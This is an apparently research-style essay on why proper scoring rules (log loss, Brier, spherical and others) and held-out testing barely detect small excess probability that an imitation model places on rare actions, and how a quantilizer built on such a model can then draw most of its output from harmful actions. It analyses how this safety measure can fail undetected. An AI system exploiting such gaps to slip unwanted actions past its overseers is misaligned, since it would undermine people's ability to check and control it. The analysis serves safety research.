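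Log loss is more sensitive to excess probability on rare actions than to excess anywhere else. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, show that for a yes-or-no event with probability p, a small error of size d raises the expected loss by about d²/[2p(1 − p)], which grows as p approaches zero. Moving 0.001 of probability onto an action that people take half the time raises the loss by two millionths of a nat. Moving it onto an action they never take raises the loss 500 times as much. That penalty would be sensible if harm were proportional to misplaced probability, but a quantilizer multiplies the misplaced probability by up to 1/α.

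### A model that is 99 percent noise

The maximum penalty is small even when contamination is very heavy. The image model that is 99 percent white noise loses at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, per image, because it still gives every real image at least a hundredth of the excellent model's probability. For a 32 by 32 image, which has 1,024 pixels, that is less than 0.005 nats per pixel. The maximum is still ln 100 for larger images, even though the log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels.

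*A note on the evaluation of generative models* also shows that such a model could still do well at tasks that start from a real image, such as removing noise, filling in a missing region or naming the object shown. Given an image x, the odds that it came from the excellent component are p_good(x)/[99 p_noise(x)], where p_good and p_noise are the probabilities under the excellent model and the noise. If the excellent model's log-likelihood for a real image is 1,000 nats higher than the noise's, the factor of 99 makes no practical difference, and the mixture behaves as if the noise weren't there. The paper uses this result to defend log-likelihood, since a model with terrible samples may be excellent for other purposes.

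Testing how well a model continues real conversations can miss contamination that affects a quantilizer. A tester might give the model the first half of a real help-desk conversation and judge the continuation. If the contamination consists of whole conversations that no employee would have, the real opening already rules them out, so the test doesn't measure how often the model would begin one. A quantilizer samples from the start of the conversation, where the contamination still has its full probability.

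### From tokens to whole outputs

Suppose that in every context a language model gives a total probability of 0.0001 to tokens people would never write there. This adds 0.0001 nats per token to its log loss. Researchers often report log loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and an error of this size would raise perplexity from 10 to 10.001.

The chance that an output of T tokens contains at least one excess token is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^T. For 1,000 tokens, this is 9.5 percent.

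| Excess per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In the running example, where a complete output has 1,000 tokens, the total excess stays at 0.001 only if the model's excess at each token is no more than one part in a million.

Ji and colleagues prove a general bound: the total variation distance between two distributions over texts is at most the sum of the distances at each token, averaged over texts that people write. In the example, the bound is 1,000 × 0.0001 = 10 percent, close to the true figure of 9.5 percent.

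The excess log loss also adds up over the whole output, to 0.1 nats. This is the correct penalty for an excess of 9.5 percent, since −ln(1 − 0.095) is 0.1. The error looks small only because reports usually give log loss per token, which divides the total by 1,000. But the total doesn't show what the excess consists of. A model that inserts one stray token into 9.5 percent of its outputs has the same log loss as a model that writes 9.5 percent of its outputs entirely as someone no employer would hire.

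Training also does not penalize what the model predicts after an excess token. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) writes the expected token-by-token loss as an average over prefixes drawn from the data. A prefix that people never write has zero weight in that average, so the model's predictions after it do not affect the expected loss. If the model generates such a prefix, it can return to normal text only by generalizing from its training data.

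Many stray tokens are presumably typing errors or odd word choices, and a sensible utility function would rank the resulting texts low. If the utility function used ranks them high, a quantilizer with α = 0.01 could draw all its output from the 9.5 percent.

### Brier, spherical and other scores

If log loss charges too little, another proper scoring rule might charge more. The choice matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different proper rules can rank two imperfect models differently even with unlimited data. They describe a large family of rules, each built from a concave function f, that is, a curve that bends downwards. The loss when action y occurs is

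f′(p̂(y)) + Σ [f(p̂(j)) − p̂(j) f′(p̂(j))],

where the sum runs over all possible actions j. The expected loss beyond that of a perfect model is

Σ [f(p̂(j)) + f′(p̂(j))(p(j) − p̂(j)) − f(p(j))].

The tangent to the curve f(u) at the model's probability lies above the curve, and each term is the gap between them at the true probability. The sum of these gaps is a Bregman divergence. With f(u) = −u ln u, the rule is log loss and the divergence is forward KL. With f(u) = −u², the rule is the Brier score (Brier, 1950) and the divergence is the sum of squared errors, Σ (p − p̂)².

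A single parameter β connects the rules that matter here. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) uses such a family for comparing statistical models, with KL divergence at β = 1 and a divergence named after Itakura and Saito in the limit β → 0. The Brier score corresponds to β = 2. In this family, the charge for an action that people never take works out as

p̂(a)^β / β.

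Under log loss (β = 1), the total penalty is δ however the model spreads the excess. When β is above 1, spreading the excess over many actions lowers the total penalty, and when β is below 1, it raises it. The table gives the penalty on the actions in A for an excess of 0.001. Since the rules have different units, the last column gives, for comparison, the difference in loss between a routine human choice (63 percent) and an unusual one (1 percent) under a perfect model.

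| Rule | All on one action | Spread over 1,000 actions | Routine against unusual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, usual scale (β = 2) | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 | 1.2 |
| Log loss (β = 1) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| Square-root rule (β = 1/2) | 0.063 | 2 | 17 |
| Itakura–Saito rule (β → 0) | infinite | infinite | 98 |

Under the Brier score, the probability lost by the human actions adds another 0.0000004 to the penalty, which is negligible. The penalty is proportional to δ², so it nearly vanishes for the errors that matter to a quantilizer with a small α.

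The spherical score is no better. It divides the probability of the action that occurred by the length of the whole probability vector, √(Σ p̂(j)²), so the expected score depends only on the angle between the model's probability vector and the true one. In case one, with all the excess on a single action, the penalty is about 0.0000008. If the excess is spread over 1,000 actions, the penalty falls by another factor of 1,000.

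A calculation by Shao and colleagues shows how little the Brier and spherical scores can respond to errors in rare probabilities. They take 100 possible labels and a target distribution that gives one label 90.1 percent and each of the others 0.1 percent, then score a model that puts everything on the first label. Log loss is infinite, but the model's Brier score is 0.8020, where a perfect model would get 0.8119, and its spherical score is 0.9010 instead of 0.9011. Their model underestimates the rare labels. If the two distributions are exchanged, the true label is always the first and the model puts 9.9 percent on the other 99, so almost a tenth of its output would be wrong. The log loss penalty for this overestimate is 0.104 nats, the Brier penalty is 0.0099 as before, and the spherical penalty is 0.00006 from a maximum score of 1.

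Shao and colleagues encountered this flatness in training. They wanted their models to leave a little probability on every token, but training with the Brier and spherical scores tended not to produce this, so they added a logarithmic term for tokens whose probability was too low. They report substantial improvements in translation and summarization from replacing log loss with these scores, including in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The translation and summarization tests used beam search, which looks for highly probable outputs, so they could hardly have revealed excess probability on rare ones. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to another type of text generator. Critics of log loss, whom Shao and colleagues cite, object that it is unbounded and sensitive to small changes in a distribution,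 but a quantilizer's designer needs more of that sensitivity, so replacing log loss with these scores would make the problem worse.

Painsky and Wornell prove a bound for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person takes an action in A. If a strictly proper loss is smooth, convex and meets two technical conditions, its divergence is at most a constant times KL divergence. The constant depends on the loss but not on the probabilities. For squared error it is 1, which gives KL(p‖p̂) ≥ (p − p̂)². In case one, the penalty under any such loss is therefore at most that loss's constant times 0.001, so none of these losses can turn an excess of δ into a penalty of order √δ.

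The square-root rule can penalize an excess more heavily than log loss because it isn't convex. Painsky and Wornell's list of common losses includes the related boosting loss, which gives a penalty of 2√[δ/(1 − δ)], or 0.063, for the same yes-or-no error. At β = 1/2, an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor also receive the same penalty. With a true probability of 0.00001 and a factor of 100, that penalty is 0.051. Relative to the yardstick in the table, the square-root rule's penalty for an excess on one action is roughly 15 times more than log loss's.

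### The rule that responds to ratios

The limit β → 0 goes further. With f(u) = ln u, and leaving out a constant, the loss is

1/p̂(y) + Σ ln p̂(j),

and the expected charge for each action is

p/p̂ − 1 − ln(p/p̂).

This penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Overestimating an action by a factor of 100 adds a penalty of 3.6 whether people take it once in 100 choices or once in a trillion, and doing so for 50 actions adds 50 times 3.6. Unlike the log loss penalty, this one corresponds to how much the error affects a quantilizer, whose guarantee depends on the same ratio. The drawback is a larger penalty for underestimates, which is 94.4 for a factor of 100. Log loss gives the same two numbers, but swapped and multiplied by ε.

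Suppose people take action A once in 100,000 choices, and compare a perfect model with one that gives A a probability of 0.001. On every choice other than A, the score's sum of logarithms gives the perfect model an advantage of ln 100, or 4.6. When a person takes A, 1/p̂(y) is 100,000 for the perfect model and 1,000 for the other, which puts the perfect model at a disadvantage of 99,000. Spread over 100,000 choices, that disadvantage is 0.99 per choice, so the perfect model is still ahead by 3.6 on average.

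But the advantage of 4.6 comes from the sum over j, which the tester can compute from the model alone, without data on what people did. A third model that gives A a probability of one in ten million gains another 4.6 on every choice outside A, although it underestimates the action by a factor of 100. Its penalty is almost ten million, but applies only when somebody takes the action. A test set of 10,000 choices has a 90 percent chance of not containing A, and on such a test set the third model scores better than the perfect one. As long as A is absent from the data, the score improves without limit as p̂(A) shrinks, so a fourth model with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would do even better.

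Log loss also favors shrinking p̂(A) on such data, but removing an excess of 0.001 lowers the loss by only 0.001 nats. Under the ratio rule the possible reduction is unlimited, so optimizing it on a finite data set pushes the probability of everything not yet seen to zero. In case one that would be correct. In general it would also eliminate every good action missing from the data, including the unusual good ideas that make a quantilizer more useful than an imitator. Painsky and Wornell's technical conditions exclude this rule for a related reason. One condition requires that the model's probability times its loss when the event occurs goes to zero as the probability does, but under the ratio rule this product approaches one.

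The sum is also hard to compute, because for whole texts it would run over every possible sequence of tokens. Shao and colleagues solve this problem for the Brier and spherical scores by scoring each next-token prediction, where the sum covers only the vocabulary, and this preserves strict propriety. The same approach would work in principle for the ratio rule, but it would give strange priorities. Suppose that at some point in a text, the vocabulary contains 30,000 tokens that people would essentially never write next. Dividing all of their probabilities by 100 would improve the score at that point by 138,000, which would far outweigh any difference in how well two models predict the remaining tokens.

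### Honest uncertainty

However heavily they penalize a given error, all of these rules give the lowest expected loss to a model that reports its uncertainty accurately. Waghmare and Ziegel state that a rule is proper exactly when reporting the true conditional probabilities, given the available information, minimizes expected loss. Suppose help-desk staff grant a certain refund in 10 percent of cases when a customer has a special contract, which one customer in 100 has, and never grant it otherwise. If the conversation doesn't reveal who has the contract, the true conditional probability of the refund is 0.001, and the model should assign it that probability every time.

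The model is also perfectly calibrated, since staff grant the refund in one of every 1,000 cases where it predicts one in 1,000. Forecasters commonly split the expected score into parts for miscalibration, the ability to discriminate between cases, and the uncertainty of the outcome, and the miscalibration part is zero for this model. Its log loss is 0.0047 nats per case higher than that of a model with access to the contracts. Of that difference, 0.0037 comes from customers with contracts, for whom it underestimates the probability of a refund, and 0.0010 comes from its overestimates for everyone else.

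Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator must leave this probability on actions it can't rule out. Better optimization of a proper score doesn't remove it, because leaving it there improves the expected score. A quantilizer with α = 0.001 and a utility function that ranks the refund first would grant the refund to every customer, including the 99 in 100 to whom the staff never would.

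## Why the charge does not show in held-out data

### The entropy of human behaviour is unknown

In the running example, the excess raises the expected log loss from 2 to 2.001 nats. To recognize 2.001 as too high, a tester would have to know the entropy of human choices to within a thousandth of a nat. For text, the best-known estimates of entropy come from scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The usual one is

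L(N, D) = E + c/N^u + k/D^v,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other five constants to the losses of many trained models. As N and D grow, the last two terms vanish and only E remains. Researchers call E the irreducible loss and usually read it as the entropy of text per token.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula in 2022, using more than 400 models, and got E = 1.6934. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, fitted the same formula and got 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimates differ by 0.124 nats, which is 124 times the charge in the running example, and the standard error alone is 30 times the charge.

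The disagreement also affects how much of a model's loss counts as error. Hoffmann's group used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and about 20 training tokens per parameter. With the original constants, the formula puts the loss of such a model at 1.92 nats per token, of which 0.23 is the model's own error. With the refitted constants, the loss is 1.97 and the error is 0.16.

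The original fit was wrong because its code averaged a quantity that it should have summed and the optimizer stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The replication has limits too, because Besiroglu and colleagues had to read each loss from the colour of a dot, which is accurate only to about 0.01 nats. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) refits the formula to 115 points from a figure and supports the replication on a related number, the exponent for how fast models should grow with computing power. The refit's confidence interval for this exponent is about 0.045 wide, compared with 0.001 in the original.

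Better optimization may not determine E either. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Depending on the data set, these fits' predictions of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. In a simpler synthetic example, the near-optimal constants formed a long, curved region in which changes in the other constants could offset a change in E. E is the loss at infinite scale, so estimating it requires the kind of extrapolation on which these fits disagree.

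Even an exact value of E would not let the tester detect an error shared by every model in the family. E is the loss that one family of models approaches on one data set as the models and their training data grow, so it includes any error that persists with scale. If every model in the family gave 0.001 too much probability to the same stray outputs, E would be 0.001 nats above the true entropy, and the tester would find no gap between a very large model's loss and E.

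All these figures are per token. If an action is a reply of 1,000 tokens, the difference between the two estimates of E grows to 124 nats per reply, while the charge for an excess mass of 0.001 remains 0.001 nats.

### Sixteen million actions

Suppose the tester somehow knows that the entropy is exactly 2 nats. The log loss on a single action has a standard deviation of 2 nats, so the average over n actions has a standard error of 2/√n. With a million actions, this is 0.002 nats, twice the charge.

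In a test of that size, the contamination adds 1,000 nats to the total loss. An unusual human choice adds 4.14 nats more than a routine one, so 241 extra unusual choices would raise the loss by about as much. The expected number of unusual choices in a million is 370,000, with a standard deviation of 483, so chance alone will often produce a difference of at least 241.

To make the charge twice the standard error, the tester needs

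n = (2 × 2/0.001)² = 16 million

actions. Even then, the measured average will be less than two standard errors above the entropy about half the time, so a tester who uses that threshold will miss the excess in one test out of two. Because the charge is squared in this formula, an excess of 0.0001 requires 1.6 billion actions.

Detecting the overestimate takes more held-out data when the samples are whole texts. If the loss on each token has a standard deviation of 2 nats and the tokens vary independently, the loss on a 1,000-token reply has a standard deviation of about 63 nats. The tester would then need 16 billion replies, or 16 trillion tokens, which is more than ten times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

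Much of the average loss also comes from a small fraction of tokens. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) measured the per-token loss of a model with 34 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. (CE is cross-entropy, or average log loss.) The mean loss was 1.442 nats per token, the median was 0.609, and 5 percent of tokens had losses above 5.57. Those 5 percent therefore contributed at least 19 percent of the mean, while the easier half of the tokens contributed at most 21 percent. So a few surprising tokens can move the mean by much more than a thousandth of a nat.

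Guo and colleagues then used the model as a teacher for students of the same size. Each student learned to match the teacher's top K token probabilities, rescaled to add up to one.

| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
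| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student has the worst mean loss but the best score from the judge, another language model that rated 200 continuations. Its training did not directly reward keeping any probability on tokens outside the teacher's top five. That presumably removed some excess probability along with some that was correct, and the mean loss mostly reflects the removal of correct probability. The student's mean loss is 0.22 nats higher than that of the student that learned from all tokens, a difference more than 200 times the charge in the running example. A developer who selected models by mean log loss would reject such a student, even if it had much less excess probability than its teacher.

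The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 120 invented facts. Between the fifth and twelfth passes through the data, the mean loss on held-out questions rose by 60 percent, to 0.346 nats, while the share of wrong answers rose only from 12.4 to 15.2 percent. The median loss stayed near 0.0001. Over all of training, the median loss had a correlation of 0.84 with the error rate, compared with 0.27 for the mean. The mean is sometimes less misleading. Mean and median agreed on which of two models was better in 96 percent of pairs among TinyStories models that differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, compared with 51 percent among the teacher and its students.

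Guo and colleagues recommend reporting several percentiles next to the mean, which is sensible for judging typical output but doesn't help with the set A. In case one the charge is the same for every human action, so every percentile rises by 0.001 nats, and nobody knows what the percentiles should have been. A judge who reads samples is also unlikely to notice the problem, since 200 samples from the contaminated model contain nothing from A 82 percent of the time.

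### Excess in a few contexts

So far the model has had the same excess in every context. Suppose instead that it overestimates A in only one context in 10,000, such as conversations in which a help-desk customer mentions a particular discontinued product. In that context the excess mass is still 0.001, and a quantilizer with α = 0.001 can still take all of its output from A. But the average charge over all contexts falls by a factor of 10,000, to a ten-millionth of a nat. The number of actions needed rises by the square of that factor, from 16 million to 1.6 × 10¹⁵.

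A tester who suspected a problem in this context could collect human actions from it alone, but would again need 16 million of them. Finding that many in ordinary traffic would require searching 160 billion conversations. An average over contexts is appropriate if the quantilizer will encounter contexts as often as they appear in the test set and each error does harm in proportion to its size. The average is misleading if someone can steer the quantilizer into an unusual context, or if a single bad plan causes most of the harm.

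### A copy of the model without A

The unknown entropy cancels if the tester compares two models on the same actions, because each model's expected score is the entropy plus that model's divergence. This is the standard way to compare forecasters, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as averaging each forecaster's realized scores over the same outcomes and preferring the lower average.

Comparing two models on the same actions also cancels much of the noise, because both have high loss on the same ones. Suppose the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per action. A difference of 0.001 nats is then two standard errors after 40,000 actions, instead of the 16 million needed without this cancellation. But two separately trained models differ in many ways, so the result would not show that excess probability caused the difference.

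The cleanest comparison is with a copy of the model that has A removed and every other probability divided by 1 − δ. The copy avoids the charge of 0.0010005 nats on each action outside A. This gain is the same for every such action, so it has no sampling noise, and the copy has the higher log-likelihood after a single human action outside A.

Removing any other set that is absent from the test also improves the score. Let B be a set of unusual but good replies that people and the model both produce with probability 0.001. A test of 1,000 actions has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, a copy of the model with B removed gains 0.0010005 nats per action, the same as the copy without A, even though the original's probability for B was correct. A tester who kept removing absent sets because the score improved each time would end up with a model that could produce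 only the actions in the test set.

If an action from the set occurs, the copy's loss is infinite. A less drastic copy, which divides the set's probability by 100 instead of removing it, gains 0.00099 nats on every action outside the set and loses 4.6 nats on every action inside it. On average, this copy is worse than the original by 0.0036 nats per action for B, and better by 0.0009 for A in case two. Only the frequency of actions in the set distinguishes A from B, so a short test in which none occur gives the same result for both.

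### Three divided by δ

How long must the test be? Suppose the model gives a set A a probability of δ, and the tester wants to know whether people really act in A that often or never do. If the model is right, the chance that n human actions contain none from A is (1 − δ)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most 5 percent, n must be at least

ln 0.05/ln(1 − δ) ≈ 3/δ.

With δ = 0.001, the exact minimum is 2,995 actions. If none of them belongs to A, the tester can reject the model's figure at 95 percent confidence. Comparing the model with the copy without A gives an equivalent result. After 2,995 such actions, the copy's log-likelihood is 3 nats higher, so the test data are e³, or about 20, times as probable under the copy as under the original.

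No choice of score can reduce this number, because people who never act in A can produce the same data as people who act in A with probability δ and otherwise choose in the same proportions. A sample of n actions from the second group contains none in A with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, and it is then distributed exactly like a sample from the first group. Any procedure, whether it uses log loss, the Brier score or any other score, must treat the two groups alike in that case. The probability of finding an overestimate when there is none, plus the probability of missing a real one, is therefore at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Bringing that sum down to 5 percent takes about 3/δ actions.

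| Excess mass δ | Human actions needed: average log loss, with the entropy known exactly | Human actions needed: absence of a set A named in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 160,000 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 16 million | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.6 billion | 30,000 |
| 0.00001 | 160 billion | 300,000 |

In the running example, detecting the excess through average log-likelihood takes more than 5,000 times as many human replies as looking for A directly. The direct check needs 3,000, which a help desk might produce in a week. A designer who wants no more than 1 percent of a quantilizer's output to come from A at α = 0.001 has to detect an excess of 0.00001, which takes 300,000 replies even with the direct check. If A has its excess in only one context in 10,000, the replies have to come from that context.

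A successful test also gives little information about the size of the overestimate. If none of 3,000 human actions are from A, the tester can conclude that people act in A less than once in 1,000 choices. The model's estimate is then too high, but perhaps only by a factor of two. In case two, the true factor is about 100, and the tester would need another 297,000 actions, none of them from A, to establish that people act in A less than once in 100,000 choices.

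The low numbers in the right-hand column apply only if the tester names A before looking at the data. Suppose the tester divides everything people do into 1,000 sets with a true probability of 0.001 each, and the model is right about all of them. After 3,000 actions, about 50 of the sets will not have occurred, and the model will appear to overestimate each of those at 95 percent confidence. If the tester lists m candidate sets in advance, correcting for this raises the required number of actions to ln(20m)/δ, which is about 9,900 for 1,000 sets and 16,800 for a million. The required number grows slowly with the length of the list, but the list must contain the right set.

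The list can't contain every set, however. A thousand possible actions can be combined into 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, and correcting for a list that long brings the number to about 696,000. There are far more possible whole texts than anyone could record, so nearly every specific text is absent from the data, and its absence alone doesn't show that the model overestimated its probability. Some person or rule has to determine which sets to check, and a quantilizer's own utility function is an obvious candidate.

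### Scores weighted towards a region

Weather forecasters and financial risk managers have a similar problem because they care most about rare outcomes. One response is to weight a score towards those outcomes. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, credit Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) with the threshold- and quantile-weighted rules that many forecasters use.

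The standard example applies to outcomes that are numbers, such as millimetres of rain. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) considers every threshold x and compares F(x), the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most x, with what happened, which counts as 1 if the outcome y was at most x and 0 otherwise. It then adds up the squared differences. The weighted version multiplies each by a weight w(x):

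∫ w(x) [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx.

If the weight is 1 above a threshold q and 0 below it, the score depends only on how well the forecast handles thresholds above q.

To apply this to a quantilizer, let the outcome be the utility of the action a person takes, and let A contain all actions with utility above q. In case one, F(x) should be 1 everywhere above q, but the contaminated model's F(x) is too low by up to δ. The charge is therefore at most δ² for each unit of utility between q and the utility of the best action in A. As with the Brier score, this is close to zero when δ is small. Multiplying the weight by a million would multiply both the charge and the sampling noise by a million.

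A weighted version of log loss is more useful here. It keeps the actions in A separate but treats everything outside A as a single outcome, "something else". In case one, people always do something else, so the loss is −ln(1 − δ) every time. This removes the 2 nats of entropy and the 2 nats of noise, which came from the ordinary choices. A perfect model's loss is also known to be zero if people never act in A.

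That condition brings back the earlier difficulty. On data without A, this score always ranks the model with the smaller p̂(A) higher, whether or not people sometimes take actions in A, and the tester needs 3/δ actions to find out whether they do. Weighting only moves the tester from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one.

The weights must also depend only on the region, not on which outcomes occurred. If a tester scored the models only on occasions when people did act in A, the model with the highest p̂(A) would score best, and in case two that is the contaminated model. Forecasters call this problem the forecaster's dilemma, in which someone who always predicts disaster scores well if only disasters are evaluated.

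### What expected scores cannot separate

Another limit remains no matter how much data is available. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that a forecast can be completely wrong about the tail of a distribution while its expected score is arbitrarily close to perfect.

As in the running example, p̂ is the mixture (1 − δ)p + δr. We write S(q, p) for the expected loss of a forecast q when the actions come from p.

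1. An expected loss is an average over actions, so the loss of p̂ on its own samples is a weighted sum: S(p̂, p̂) = (1 − δ)S(p̂, p) + δS(p̂, r).
2. A proper rule gives the true distribution the lowest expected loss. So S(p̂, p̂) is at most S(p, p̂), and S(p̂, r) is at least S(r, r).
3. Putting these into the first line gives (1 − δ)S(p̂, p) ≤ S(p, p̂) − δS(r, r).
4. S(p, p̂) is itself a weighted sum, (1 − δ)S(p, p) + δS(p, r). Substituting it and dividing by 1 − δ gives

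S(p̂, p) − S(p, p) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [S(p, r) − S(r, r)].

The left side is the charge for the contamination. The last bracket is the extra loss from using the human distribution as a forecast if all actions came from r. This loss doesn't depend on δ, so if it is finite, the charge goes to zero as δ does.

Brehmer and Strokorb call a property of a distribution a max-functional if its value for any mixture of two distributions is the larger of their two values, however small the weight of either. The highest outcome that a distribution allows is a max-functional. For example, a forecast that gives a 200-metre flood a one-in-a-trillion chance still allows a 200-metre flood. The standard measures of how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes falls are also max-functionals. If r has the larger value of such a property, mixing a tiny amount of r into p raises the property to that value but hardly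 changes the expected score.

Brehmer and Strokorb also show that no score can always give the true value of a max-functional a better expected score than any other answer, unless the functional is constant. The same goes for any property that takes only a finite number of values, such as whether people ever act in A. Suppose a loss for answering yes or no always gave the true answer the lower expected loss. If people never act in A, "no" must have a lower expected loss than "yes" by some margin. If they instead act in A with a tiny enough probability, the expected losses change only slightly, so "no" still has the lower expected loss even though the true answer is now "yes". Calculating the answer from several other scored quantities doesn't generally help either. It works for the variance, which follows from two averages, but they prove that under mild conditions no finite number of well-behaved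 quantities is enough for an unbounded max-functional.

### From tails to actions

Brehmer and Strokorb write about numerical outcomes, but the inequality above requires only a proper rule and a mixture, so it also holds for a list of actions, with no numbers or ordering. The size of the bound depends on the bracket. For log loss in case two, the bracket is ln 100,000, or 11.5, so the charge is at most 0.0115 nats. The actual charge is 0.00095 nats. For the Brier score in case one, with all the excess on one action, the bound is 0.0014 and the actual charge is a thousand times smaller. For log loss in case one, the bracket is infinite because the human distribution gives no probability to actions from r, so the inequality gives no finite bound. Direct calculation shows that the charge is still only 0.001 nats.

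A proper rule is exempt from the theorem only if its bracket is infinite. The ratio-based rule in the previous section is exempt because its charge in case one is infinite for any positive δ.

Two properties of a contaminated model matter for a quantilizer, and they behave differently as δ shrinks. The first is the largest ratio of model probability to human probability, on which the guarantee against arbitrary hidden costs depends. In case one this ratio is infinite whether δ is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so it acts like a max-functional, and a model can have a nearly perfect expected score and still provide no guarantee. The second is the share of the quantilizer's output that comes from A, which is at most δ/α and so falls to zero with δ when α is fixed. For this share the theorem is not a serious obstacle, and the practical obstacles are the unknown entropy and the amount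 of data.

Even the first conclusion requires either actions that people never take or infinitely many actions with ever smaller probabilities. If there are finitely many actions and people take each with nonzero probability, the largest ratio approaches 1 as δ shrinks, so a good enough score does ensure a good guarantee. There are only finitely many texts of 1,000 tokens, but some are so improbable that δ would have to be extremely small for the score to ensure this.

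Brehmer and Strokorb point to a way around their result. People who study extremes often ultimately want a less extreme quantity, such as a high quantile or the average beyond it, which financial analysts call the expected shortfall. A single score can evaluate forecasts of these two together. The expected utility of a quantilizer with the true human distribution is a quantity of this type, because it is the average utility in the top fraction α of human actions. It can therefore be scored, but it leaves out the hidden costs that motivate quantilizers. If α is one thousandth, only 1,000 of every million human actions fall in the top fraction, and Brehmer and Strokorb caution that a score can be sound in theory and still vary too much for a sample of practical size.

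### Many scores at once

Each score overlooks some contaminated models, and Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using a large collection of scores does not solve this. Suppose that for every forecast whose tail is heavier than the truth, at least one score in the collection imposes a charge above some fixed minimum. Then, if any of those heavier-tailed distributions is the truth and the original distribution is the forecast, the largest charge in the collection is infinite, an outcome Allen and colleagues describe as "all or nothing".

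The proof applies the inequality above to ever smaller values of δ. Each mixture still has a heavy tail, so some score must give it the minimum charge. That score's bracket must then be at least (1 − δ)/δ times the minimum, which grows without limit as δ shrinks. If a score gives the same charge when forecast and truth are swapped, as the CRPS does, the original heavy-tailed forecasts also receive an infinite charge.

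For example, suppose the collection for the set A consists of the squared error in the probability of A, multiplied by 1, 10, 100 and so on without end. However small the excess is, at least one of these scores gives it a charge of 1 or more. But the largest charge is infinite whether the excess is 0.001 or one in a billion, so it can't be used to rank imperfect models, which is the main reason to use scores.

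Allen and colleagues suggest checking the tail separately, with a two-part test of tail calibration. The first part divides how often outcomes exceed a high threshold by the average forecast probability of exceeding it, and this ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The second checks whether the forecasts correctly describe how far those outcomes exceed the threshold. The first part is sufficient if the forecast is the same every time. The corresponding ratio for A is p(A)/p̂(A), which is zero in case one and about 0.01 in case two. The error is therefore obvious in principle, but in a sample of 3,000 human actions it appears as zero actions instead of the model's predicted three.

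When forecasts vary with the context, errors in opposite directions can cancel in such a check. In one of Allen and colleagues' examples, a forecaster passes despite giving 1.5 times the correct probability of exceeding every high threshold half of the time and 0.5 times the correct probability otherwise. A model of the help desk could pass in the same way. Suppose that in half of all conversations staff never grant a certain refund and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, while in the other half they grant it three times in 1,000 and the model gives it a probability of 0.002. The predicted and actual totals then agree, but a quantilizer with α = 0.001 that ranks the refund first would grant it in every conversation of the first kind.

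## Excess probability in models trained on log loss

When a model is trained on log loss, it helps to put some probability on actions missing from the data, because the expected loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything people do. An action that people take once in a million choices has a 37 percent chance of not appearing among a million observations, and a model that copied the observed frequencies would then give it zero probability.

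The learner must therefore decide how much total probability to give the missing actions without knowing their true total, which statisticians call the missing mass. Its expected log loss is lowest if it assigns the average over the possibilities it considers, as with the refunds that depended on a hidden contract. Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator similarly averages over programs. If people never take any of the missing actions, all the probability the learner gave them is excess mass.

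### Adding one half to every count

The simplest way to avoid zeros is to pretend that every action occurred slightly more often than it did. If action i occurred n(i) times in n observations and there are K possible actions, adding γ to every count gives

p̂(i) = [n(i) + γ]/(n + Kγ).

Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, traces the version with γ = 1 to Laplace. This version gives the correct prediction for someone who initially considers all distributions over the K actions equally plausible. Krichevsky and Trofimov proposed γ = 1/2 in 1981.

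Suppose people use only 100 of 10,000 possible actions, each about equally often, and the learner observes a million choices. Adding one half to each action's count creates 5,000 imaginary observations, 4,950 of them for the 9,900 unused actions. These actions receive 4,950/1,005,000 of the probability, or 0.49 percent. The excess raises the expected log loss by 0.0049 nats, and small errors on the 100 used actions bring the total increase to 0.0050. If the utility function ranks the unused actions above the others, a quantilizer with α = 0.005 draws 98.5 percent of its output from them.

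The rule gives each unused action the same probability, about one in two million, whether it is absurd or tempting. If only 99 of the 9,900 unused actions rank above what people do, they make up 1 percent of the output at α = 0.005 and 98.5 percent at α = 0.00005.

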